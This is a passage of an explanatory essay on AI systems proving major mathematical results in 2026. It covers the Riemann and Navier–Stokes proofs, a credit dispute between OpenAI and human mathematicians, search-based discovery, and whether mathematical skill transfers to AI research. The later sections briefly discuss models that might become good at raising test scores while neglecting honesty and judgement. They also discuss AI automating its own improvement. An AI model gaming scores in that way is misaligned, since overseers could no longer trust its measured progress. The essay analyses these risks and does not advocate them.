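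Claude has since produced a proof much like the one He imagined. Lean accepts it, but Alpöge thought the explanation in ordinary language was too bad to publish. Other mathematicians can still use the result at once, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those theorems now hold without the "if". In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true.

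Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, says that the goal of mathematics is to understand, and that a machine that only reports that a theorem is true does not achieve this goal (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Some mathematicians go further and argue that an early answer can harm a field.

A bare answer is most useful when it surprises people. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it was true changed few minds. Nearly everyone had also expected the unit distance conjecture to be true, but a counterexample disproved it. Thomas Bloom asked whether the counterexample had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes" because it showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than specialists had suspected. By August, OpenAI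 could list five later papers inspired by it. However, people could read and adapt the argument behind the counterexample, so it is better evidence for AI as a source of ideas than for He's oracle.

### Practical uses

Mathematics with no obvious use has often turned out to be useful. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, gives medical scanning as an example in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*. MRI patients once had to lie still for half an hour or more. Modern scanners are much faster, largely because of compressed sensing, a technique from the mid-2000s that reconstructs an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary.

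It works because most images contain much less information than their number of pixels suggests. Suppose a list has 100 numbers, and all but one are zero. Reading every number takes 100 measurements, but two are enough to work out the list. The first is the sum of all the numbers, and the second is the sum after multiplying each number by its position. If the results are 7 and 301, the nonzero number is 7, and it is in position 43, because 301 ÷ 7 = 43.

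A suitable transformation turns a medical image into a list of numbers that are mostly close to zero. Many images could fit the few measurements that the scanner takes, so a computer chooses the one whose transformed numbers have the smallest sum of absolute values. The theorems of compressed sensing give the number of measurements needed for that choice to be right. Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician, saw the method reconstruct a test image perfectly in a simulation before anyone could explain it, and he and Terence Tao then worked out why. Engineers learned from the proofs when they could trust the method, but the method itself made scans faster.

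A programmer can use a fast algorithm without following its proof, so Manderscheid goes too far when he argues that nobody can apply mathematics without knowing why it works. He is more convincing when he says that compressed sensing depended on asking the right question, which he doubts AI could have done.

The number theorist G. H. Hardy misjudged which mathematics would be useful. In 1940 he wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In 1977 three researchers at MIT used it to invent RSA, a form of encryption that governments, armies and banks adopted. In a toy version, the public numbers are 33 and 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver uses a secret number, 7, to calculate 31⁷, then divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original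 message.

Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the secret number, so real RSA systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. The receiver can always recover the message because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the 18th century. But nobody has proved that factoring such large numbers is hard, so the secrecy rests on an assumption. That proof would matter most to RSA's users, who have relied on the system for decades without it.

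Hardy's mistake is a good reason to expect some of the new AI results to have uses that nobody can foresee, but a weaker reason to expect those uses soon. About two centuries passed before anyone found a use for Euler's theorem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao wrote that a solution would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, because engineers already know what fluid simulations can and cannot do. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at OpenAI, gives a similar example in OpenAI's *What happens now that AI is good at math?* He spent three evenings with ChatGPT settling a 42-year-old question about the worst-case behaviour of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard optimisation technique that people had used for decades without the answer.

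Sometimes a proof does show that a better method exists. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, means that there are faster algorithms for certain problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says that the hypothesis had implications for fields from computational biology to database management. As with the new way of multiplying matrices, it may take a long time to find out whether the algorithms are fast enough to use.

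Many scientists benefit more immediately from AI that is competent at mathematics than from AI that is superhuman. Ryu said in April 2026 that ChatGPT could do all the mathematics needed by physicists or chemists who use advanced mathematics but do not invent it. OpenAI says that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and most of them do not need a model that can beat the best mathematicians. The practical case for superhuman ability depends on new methods, and AI has a much shorter record of producing those than of producing proofs.

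### A training ground for reasoning

When OpenAI (2026) announced the unit distance result, it called mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning" because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. It expected that a model that could keep a complicated argument coherent would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. It also described the result as a step towards automated research, including research on AI itself.

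Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems, said on the company's podcast that a single mistake in a proof ruins everything after it, so a model that can solve hard problems must think for a long time and notice its own errors. He hoped that this habit would carry over to other fields, just as people are taught mathematics so that they learn to think logically. He also expected similar progress in all the sciences, because OpenAI does not use special training techniques for mathematics.

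The company's Olympiad team saw mathematics in much the same way. Alex Wei told Sequoia Capital that the team wanted better general techniques for reinforcement learning rather than a model that was great at competitions. Noam Brown recalled telling a Stanford mathematician, who had proposed working together on hard problems, that improving general reasoning was the most promising way to solve them. If Brown was right, a company that wanted good general models would end up with superhuman mathematical ability partly as a by-product.

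Google DeepMind's Thang Luong measured progress by the length of a proof. In May 2026 he told Nature that Google's internal models might soon manage ten pages, and that his team was working towards a hundred, which the models could not yet do. Five months later OpenAI announced a Yang–Mills proof more than a thousand pages long. Length is a crude measure, but a long proof that Lean accepts is good evidence that a model can sustain a coherent argument.

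A better score in mathematics does not show that a model has improved at anything else, and Bubeck presented transfer to other fields as a hope. People who fear advanced AI worry about the same transfer. If mathematical training makes AI much better at AI research, OpenAI will have achieved one of its stated aims, and Yudkowsky's worry will look much more reasonable.

### Avigad's case for taking charge

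Avigad directs an American institute that helps mathematicians adopt new reasoning software. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) predicted in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can. He urged mathematicians to "own" the technology instead of fighting it, and to use it to do the mathematics they already love, but better. He asked whether it would be so bad if AI helped to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

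He also described how this could go wrong. Sidharth Hariharan, a graduate student, had spent almost two years helping to lead a team translating the 8-dimensional sphere packing proof into Lean. The company Math, Inc. contributed in November 2025, stopped communicating, and finished the translation with its AI, Gauss. Avigad thought the finished code was close to worthless by itself, because nobody had doubted the theorem. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build libraries that others could use. After members of the Lean community intervened, the company gave the team credit and promised to help improve the code.

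By August, Avigad was more critical of the companies. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) complains that they have spent billions of dollars on theorem-proving language models "in the rush to impress investors". He wants mathematicians to develop other tools, such as neural networks that find patterns in mathematical data and programs that search systematically for objects with unusual properties. He says that mathematics departments have discouraged this by giving job applicants no credit for computer science papers, and that many young specialists have left for industry.

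Avigad thinks it is a mistake to see mathematicians as competing with AI, just as a driver does not compete with a car. The comparison works less well if the companies that make AI also compete with mathematicians. A few companies own the strongest models, and few universities could pay for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimated that the computing for all the problems OpenAI attempted at the time would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra. Mathematicians can realistically own Lean, its library and smaller specialised tools, so the programme in Avigad's August essay is more practical than the slogan in his first essay.

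### Publicity and rivalry

Investors have cared about mathematical milestones for years. Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia recalled in the Olympiad interview that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had an Olympiad gold medal on his slides when he pitched to the firm in 2021. The company's scientific reasons may still be sincere, since a result that tests a model well can also impress investors. But famous problems and fast results attract publicity, while mathematicians often prefer a readable proof or a useful new idea.

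The Navier–Stokes proof brought these interests into conflict. It drew on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed over several years. They combined infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each well behaved by itself, so that the total flow broke down. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow. Buckmaster and Alpöge's team and OpenAI's team both seem to have found a way around this, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

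Buckmaster and Alpöge made their breakthrough on fluids without viscosity on 15 August. OpenAI heard a garbled rumour of it on 1 September and started its own effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Altman later admitted that the rumour was about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". The pair published their results late on 7 September, before they had finished making them readable, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next morning. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair were first to solve the version of the problem that has no viscosity and allows an outside force.

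They still disagree about several things:

- **The approach.** Buckmaster said that almost nobody else was using an outside force to attack the problem, and suspected that OpenAI had learned of the idea from rumours about his work. OpenAI said it had given separate groups of agents every version of the problem, and had concentrated on Navier–Stokes after about 100 agents solved a related problem with no outside force. Bubeck told reporters that this earlier solution was totally different from the pair's, but that the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the Spaniards' published work by themselves.
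- **The data.** The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies seeing them, but its admission about anonymised data leaves open an indirect influence. The company began training the new model on 28 August, 13 days after their breakthrough, so the dates do not settle the matter. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* says that it would help to know which plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.
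- **Authorship.** Buckmaster said that Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck said he never wanted to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He had offered to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and had said this would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. They may be describing the same conversation about OpenAI's paper.
- **The threat.** When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck apologised for his wording, but said he was responding to unfounded accusations.
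- **Human involvement.** Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster disputed. OpenAI's own account describes people choosing where to concentrate the agents and passing useful ideas between groups. Bubeck says that nobody on the team knew enough about fluids to contribute to the mathematics itself.

No independent investigation has tested these accounts. In its defence, OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, suggested they should get the prize, and did not claim the money itself. But the company's admitted reason for starting is still hard to reconcile with mathematical norms. Understanding AI argues that the same behaviour might be reasonable between rival companies, but that mathematicians will hide promising ideas if they expect it.

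OpenAI later set up an independent advisory group, which urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose their prompts and computing costs, and avoid turning mathematics into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. For the October release, OpenAI published an average computing cost but not its prompts or the cost of each problem, Dent reports. On the same day, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions.

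Buckmaster still uses AI, but he told CNBC in October that he avoids typing ideas he considers original into it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He also worries that reviewers may be using AI to summarise confidential research proposals. The law gives mathematicians little protection, as Im (2026) explains in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*. Copyright covers how they write up an idea but not the idea itself, and a court might decide that they gave up any trade secret protection by typing the idea into a chatbot.

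## Does AI need superhuman reasoning to make mathematical discoveries?

AI companies hope that skill at mathematics will carry over to other fields. This hope assumes that famous problems need exceptional reasoning, so that when the best mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for decades, only reasoning better than theirs can solve it. Those mathematicians had talent, time and a strong motive, so it is natural to think that one of them would have succeeded if human reasoning were enough.

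A problem can also stay open because nobody tries the approach that works, as happened with the unit distance conjecture. An AI system can beat people at such a problem without reasoning better than they do. It may know more of the literature, persist with an argument that would take a person years to finish, or make thousands more attempts. The claim that AI needs superhuman reasoning to make mathematical discoveries is right only if those discoveries depend on insight, which means seeing a connection that an expert would miss even with all the relevant facts.

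### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge had planned since he was a student to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and he had tried to learn every tool that might help. The letter he published with the proof describes how he and Claude divided the work.

He built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, even when a triple root is counted three times. If a polynomial of degree 12 has a triple root at every solution of the equation, then the equation has at most four solutions. For a given degree, the more often each root repeats, the tighter the limit. Derivatives can detect repeated roots. For example, (*x* − 2)² is zero at 2, and so is its derivative, 2(*x* − 2). A whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so the method does not carry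 over to the primes.

Alpöge recognised a version of Stepanov's argument, without the repeated roots, among the results OpenAI released in October. He and Claude then looked for a replacement for the repetition and settled on chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift stands in for one more repetition. Claude suggested that the number of lifts should be about the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would take about a thousand lifts. Alpöge predicted that this would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also admitted that he had little mastery of the symmetrical functions in the later steps, so Claude was the expert from there on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* also credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length.

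The length of the chain is probably the best example so far of a superhuman insight by an AI model. But Claude could have reached it after trying many lengths that failed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or computing budget. His description of Claude's steps partly paraphrases a summary that Claude wrote, and he warned that it "might make zero sense".

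Breadth of knowledge explains some of Claude's advantage. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory among the proof's tools, each of which is its own specialism. Alpöge had prepared for this problem for years and was still out of his depth, while Claude could use all of these tools within six weeks.

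The length of the proof is much weaker evidence. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to less than half a percent of its original length. Alpöge has acknowledged that his code contains many unnecessary developments, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also said that he had been joking about the written version of more than 250,000 pages.

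Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that people may have lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put together the known ideas in the earlier quasi-Riemann proof. Courage has little to do with reasoning. A mathematician who spends five years on an unlikely combination of ideas risks a career, while a company that sets a model to work on it risks some computing time. If courage was what people lacked, the proof did not need superhuman reasoning.

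Alessandro Masullo's unfinished attempt without AI could still show that a person was able to prove the full hypothesis. But if he closes its gaps now, that will be weaker evidence than a finished proof in October would have been, because he now knows the hypothesis is true and can consult another proof.

### A result that came from many attempts

It is easier to judge how Claude found in August that about two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, because *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) uses the full transcript to describe the discovery.

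Claude rejected the 106 ideas that had survived from its first attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Some restated known theorems, and others restated the hypothesis itself. It then started 23 agents, each with a different approach. Each agent had to test its argument on functions that resemble the zeta function but do not obey the hypothesis, since an argument that also proves the hypothesis for those functions must be wrong. Most of the agents reported that their approach would not work.

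According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), one agent worked for about three and a half hours, trying to limit the number of zeros off the line. Its intended method gave no limit, but the agent noticed that the same calculation was informative if it counted positive quantities instead of negative ones.

The argument the agent found is simple in outline. Zeros off the line come in pairs. The argument uses a count, calculated from the primes, to which each zero on the line and each pair off it adds at most 1. For every 100 zeros, the count is at least 75. If 25 pairs were off the line, 50 zeros would be left on it, and the count could just reach 75. With more pairs off the line, the count could not reach 75, so at least half of the zeros are on the line.

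Claude at first treated this as a mistake, because decades of human work had not got that far. It gave the argument to three reviewing agents, each looking for a different kind of error, and none found any. Another agent then replaced part of the argument with a sharper inequality, which raised the proportion to two thirds.

A human expert could plausibly have found this result. The argument is short, uses fairly standard linear algebra, and answers a question that Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had recently asked in print. Turning the calculation round took some ingenuity, but people make moves like that too. However, few mathematicians could get 23 colleagues to spend a night on ideas that will almost certainly fail.

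### Discovery by search

Some programs make discoveries with much less reasoning about the problem. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes trying it on 67 problems.

One of their illustrations is a puzzle about networks. The aim is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four. With only five points, the best answer is a pentagon, which has five links. AlphaEvolve works on such a puzzle like this:

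1. The user supplies a program that scores any network, for example by counting the links and taking off points for forbidden triangles and loops.
2. A language model writes slightly different programs that each draw a network.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the programs and scores what they draw.
4. It gives some of the best programs back to the language model, asks for variations, and repeats the process.

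AlphaEvolve varies programs instead of individual links because good answers often have short descriptions. For example, "join each point to the next, and the last to the first" is enough to describe a pentagon. For harder problems, the programs search for an answer instead of drawing one directly. Each program might have 100 seconds to search through millions of candidates, so one slow request to the language model leads to many quick checks.

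AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Javier Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each. Terence Tao described AI models of that time as good at finding "low-hanging fruit" in long lists of problems.

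The team also tested how much the quality of the language model matters. More attempts can make up for a weaker model, but only up to a point. On a fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many requests as one that cost at least 15 times as much for the same amount of text. On a harder problem about geometric objects called Nikodym sets, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions.

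Search can also turn up things that nobody was looking for. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study the ways of reordering a set of items, such as a pack of cards. They wanted pairs of orderings that maximised a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve wrote about 50 lines of code, which shrank to about five when the number of items was a power of 2. The mathematicians analysed the short version and recognised that it described high-dimensional cubes, a pattern that specialists had missed for 50 years.

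*Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki, 2026) describes a similar division of labour with an older kind of program, the SAT solver, which looks for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions. The project looked for networks with no large group of points that are all linked or all unlinked. The pentagon is a small example, since no three of its points are all linked or all unlinked. SAT solvers found most of the examples, and code written by a language model was used where the solvers were unsuitable. The researchers then looked for patterns in the examples and conjectured a general construction.

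The AlphaEvolve team says its system struggles when a problem has no score that rises smoothly as answers improve. A half-finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such score, because Lean can only accept a complete proof or reject it, so a person or an AI has to judge which unfinished ideas are promising. Ernest Ryu did this himself when he used ChatGPT to prove his result about Nesterov's method. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and he put the correct steps into the next prompt. In the August work on the zeta function, Claude's agents did nearly all of this judging. That is an advance on AlphaEvolve, even if no single step was beyond a good mathematician.

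### Can AI invent concepts?

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, argued in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) that solving famous problems does not show that AI can invent new concepts. He was writing in October 2026, before the Riemann proof. He thinks established fields suit AI unusually well because people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and published many methods, so AI can search the literature and combine what it finds. Jacob Tsimerman had called mathematics a closed system, and Klainerman replies that it looks closed only to people who think its purpose is to settle famous problems.

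His best example is the search for formulas that solve equations. Schoolchildren learn one for quadratic equations, and there are longer ones for equations of degree three and four. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula works for every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois soon went further by studying the symmetries among an equation's roots, which form what mathematicians now call a group. This group determines whether the equation can be solved by arithmetic and taking roots. For example, *x*⁵ − 2 = 0 can, because the fifth root of 2 is a solution, but *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0 cannot. Groups are now used throughout mathematics and physics. Klainerman would accept that AI can produce a proof like Abel's, but sees no evidence that it can come up with a concept like Galois's.

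Klainerman also doubts that the usual training methods can produce this ability. Developers train a model by giving it something to minimise or maximise, such as its errors in guessing the next word. He asks what that quantity would be for the discovery of algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics. He adds that models learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking that led to a new idea. This second point is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning rewards models for their own attempts and doesn't need a record of how people thought.

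The obvious reply is Tsimerman's objection that people keep moving the line. In *Notes on a path to AI assistance in mathematical reasoning*, from a 2023 workshop, Kontorovich (2023) described two goals as "distant science fiction". The first was for AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps with a million-line proof that nobody could understand, and the second was for it to make its own beautiful definitions, conjectures and theorems. AI reached the first goal in three and a half years. Tao had guessed 2050 for the hypothesis because, as Mowshowitz recalls, it needed "something beyond current AI". Klainerman himself wrote in October that handing over theorem proving entirely to AI was still far off.

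This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what AI will never do, including Klainerman's, but it does not refute his argument. The limits AI has passed were mostly on finding proofs, which a computer can check. Nobody has an equally good test for concepts, so the method that produced this progress may not work as well for developing them. Tsimerman's opposite prediction, that AI will propose insightful definitions and conjectures within a few years, also goes beyond the evidence.

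Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI mathematician*, offer one answer to Klainerman's question about what to maximise. They suggest that a good collection of theorems takes little space to write down but allows many other statements to be proved in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it improves the collection in this sense.

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer, 5,050, in three operations, and it works for every other value of *n*. A list of the first thousand such sums would also save work, but it is long and doesn't include the next one, so the formula is a much better addition to the collection. The Riemann hypothesis would score well too, because it can be stated in one line and hundreds of other results follow from it.

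Bengio and Whitammer also propose a measure that is easier to calculate. Researchers could train a model on a collection of theorems and test how well it guesses whether other statements are provable before it tries to prove them. Part of Mathlib, hidden from the model during training, could serve as the test.

Both measures have a problem that the 2024 essay only partly addresses. Most provable statements are dull, so the measures need a list, or at least a probability distribution, of the statements worth proving. People would probably have to supply it, so it would reflect their taste. A new concept can also take a long time to become useful. Groups made many later proofs shorter, but most of those proofs did not exist when Galois was alive, so a model judged on the mathematics of his day might have gained little by keeping the concept of a group. The proposal shows that Klainerman's question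 has possible answers, but nobody has used it to train a model that invents important concepts.

### Which discoveries need it

When a computer can score every candidate, as it can for networks and many counterexamples, discovery requires search but not superhuman reasoning. Better models help with the harder cases, but the small model's success suggests that many of these problems were open mainly because few people had tried them.

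Results that join known ideas, such as the unit distance counterexample and the August theorem on the zeros, do not need superhuman reasoning either. Finding them takes someone who knows both ideas and is willing to try an unlikely combination. AI has a large advantage at this because it has read far more than any person and can make many failed attempts. Many more open problems are probably of this kind. If so, AI can keep solving famous problems for some time without becoming more insightful than people.

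The evidence about long proofs is mixed. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a set of open problems that its compilers thought publicly available models could not solve. GPT-6 Astra solved none of them, with two hours for each. OpenAI's internal models returned 21 proposed solutions, and the compilers judged ten of them genuine. One was a proof that matches the members of two collections one to one, which takes more than checking candidates. But OpenAI used a different model and its own system for running it, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from more computing.

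The Riemann proof is the discovery most likely to have needed superhuman reasoning, and mathematicians have started to narrow down where that reasoning would be. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page draft guide that reduces the hypothesis to an upper bound on a sum over prime powers and a few more familiar results. The guide breaks the bound into thirteen statements that it does not prove, and it lists the published results that the Lean code uses. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation that also leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. If specialists can prove these bounds by familiar methods, Claude's main advantages were breadth and speed. If the bounds depend on something like the chain of a thousand lifts and nobody can find a more ordinary route, the case for superhuman insight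 becomes strong.

We do not yet know whether AI can invent concepts, and one of Klainerman's examples would make a good test. He thinks we learn little about real fluids from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution because the flow it describes is so contrived. He would rather see a proof that fluids stay smooth for all but a rare set of starting conditions. Nobody has defined that set precisely, so an AI system would have to find the right definition before it could solve the problem.

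## Does mathematical ability bring other powerful abilities with it?

A program that could prove theorems and do nothing else would mainly interest mathematicians. Many other people paid attention to the Riemann proof because they suspected that an AI able to find it could do much else. Some had said so years earlier.

### A warning sign chosen in advance

During a coffee break at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, several mathematicians agreed that they didn't mind whether a person or a computer solved their favourite open problem. A journalist asked whether that included the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, who published the log of checks on Claude's proof two years later, replied that an AI that could prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that if that happened, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems".

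The exchange appears in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, which also explains why the Riemann hypothesis is considered so hard. Number theorists did not know how to begin a proof. James Maynard and Larry Guth had recently made the biggest advance in decades, but it only slightly improved what mathematicians knew about possible zeros off the critical line. Maynard called it a workaround and expected a real proof to need a lot of new mathematics. An AI that found such a proof would presumably be able to invent new ideas, and might then do so in other fields too.

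Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same connection in December 2024, just after an AI model made a large leap on mathematical benchmarks. He told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, because the news was predictable even if its date was not. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky wrote after the proof that people had been naming this result as the sign of dangerously advanced AI for three decades.

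With thousands of attempts, as in OpenAI's October release, a model can look brilliant by solving whichever famous problems happen to suit it. Yudkowsky argues that this can't explain the Riemann proof, because people had picked the problem long before any AI could attempt it.

That answers the charge of cherry-picking, but people may still have been wrong about what the problem required. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this mistake about chess in 1979, when he guessed that a program able to beat everyone at it would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which was built only for chess and could do nothing else, beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second. Success on the Riemann hypothesis may also be a misleading sign of general ability if Claude relied mainly on breadth and persistence, which specialists have yet to settle. But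 unlike Deep Blue, Claude also writes software and answers questions about law or medicine.

The proof was less of a shock to people who had followed the results of that summer and autumn. Mowshowitz, who had advised his readers in December 2024 to feel the shock in advance, felt only "a small lurch" at the news. The earlier mathematical results had already mostly changed his mind.

### Anything with a definite test

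Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

1. Developers can train a model by rewarding whatever passes a reliable test.
2. In mathematics, training of this kind has produced a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.
3. The method does not depend on anything peculiar to mathematics, so it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".
4. Developers can test whether one AI model is better than another.
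5. The same method should therefore make AI very good at improving AI, and each improved model can work on the next.

Yudkowsky treats the proof as evidence of what the training method can do. Developers would repeat the training with a different test to develop other abilities, so his argument holds even if mathematical skill doesn't carry over to other work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI expressed a different hope, that the patience a model learns from proofs might carry over to other fields.

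The argument assumes that the training method made the difference. Anthropic has not published how it trained the model Alpöge used, and OpenAI's Olympiad team said in 2025 that it was making progress on tasks that are hard to verify. If the strongest models owe much of their skill to techniques for such tasks, the worry also applies to tasks a computer can't check, and Yudkowsky's version is too narrow.

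The claim that developers can test for a better AI is the weakest step in the argument. To test an idea for improving training, a researcher can train two small models on the same text with the same computing power, one with the idea and one without, and see which is better at predicting unseen text. The test gives a definite result, but the idea may fail in a model a thousand times larger, where a single trial can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Lean can usually check a proof far sooner and with far less computing power. A score for predicting text also leaves out honesty and good judgement, for which nobody has a definite test. A model trained this way might become very good at raising scores while improving little at whatever the scores omit. That would do little to ease the concerns of Yudkowsky, who fears AI that is powerful and carelessly aligned.

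### Wang's argument from difficulty

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reached a similar conclusion in an essay comparing how hard different problems are. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the essay, posted on X on 22 November, had more than 8 million views within half a day.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did extremely well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students. Wang thinks its hardest problems demand more raw intelligence than the daily work of most engineers and business people. Models were then still poor at that work, so he infers that they lacked something else, such as context and practical knowledge. Developers spent the next two years filling those gaps, and AI became good at coding and cybersecurity.

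Wang then applies the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis. He considers it harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, so he thinks the remaining obstacles for AI are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his conclusion that AI research is "certainly much less intellectually demanding" than proving the hypothesis. Wang says models will therefore be clever enough to automate all AI research and to speed up research on biology and weapons.

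His two examples of progress since 2024, programming and breaking into computers, both come from fields with clear tests of success. They fit Yudkowsky's explanation as well as Wang's, and they do not show that AI catches up as fast in fields where experts disagree about what counts as good work.

Wang also assumes that the remaining work is easy. According to Business Today, he calls the atomic bomb "a homework problem" beside the Riemann hypothesis. Yet most of the money for the American bomb project was spent on factories to make enriched uranium and plutonium. If know-how, plumbing and experimentation made up most of that project, they could hold AI back for a long time in other fields, particularly where an experiment takes months.

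The economist Noah Smith predicts on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI will become better than Terence Tao at mathematics but perhaps never much better than the most thoughtful people at recommending films or deciding where to have lunch. His reason is that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, it is limited by how much information the data contain. Someone who has watched a fair coin land a thousand times can still predict the next toss only half the time, however clever they are. This is a good objection to Wang's claim about "every field", but it applies less to AI research, where a model can run experiments and collect more data.

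Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, said in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast before the proof that people who ask whether an AI that solves a Millennium problem could also do office work assume that the same thing limits AI at both. Ability can be uneven even within mathematics. Google DeepMind's systems missed a gold medal at the 2024 Olympiad because they were weak at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and Sanderson thought they would have won gold if the exam had included more geometry.

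Wang has mixed interests here. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, and predictions of superintelligence help justify the cost. But he was praising a competitor's model, and Meta's best one scores below several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a widely used index, as Hindustan Times points out. He also criticised his own industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. After people on the American left and right reacted with alarm, he repeated that superintelligence was not inevitable and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its models by months.

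### Training on mathematics alone

To test directly whether mathematical skill improves other abilities, researchers train a small model only on mathematics and measure how those abilities change.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than 20 published reasoning models. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other areas. The training method seemed to explain which models improved more broadly, so the team trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems using two methods. Some copies imitated worked solutions from a stronger model, and another used reinforcement learning.

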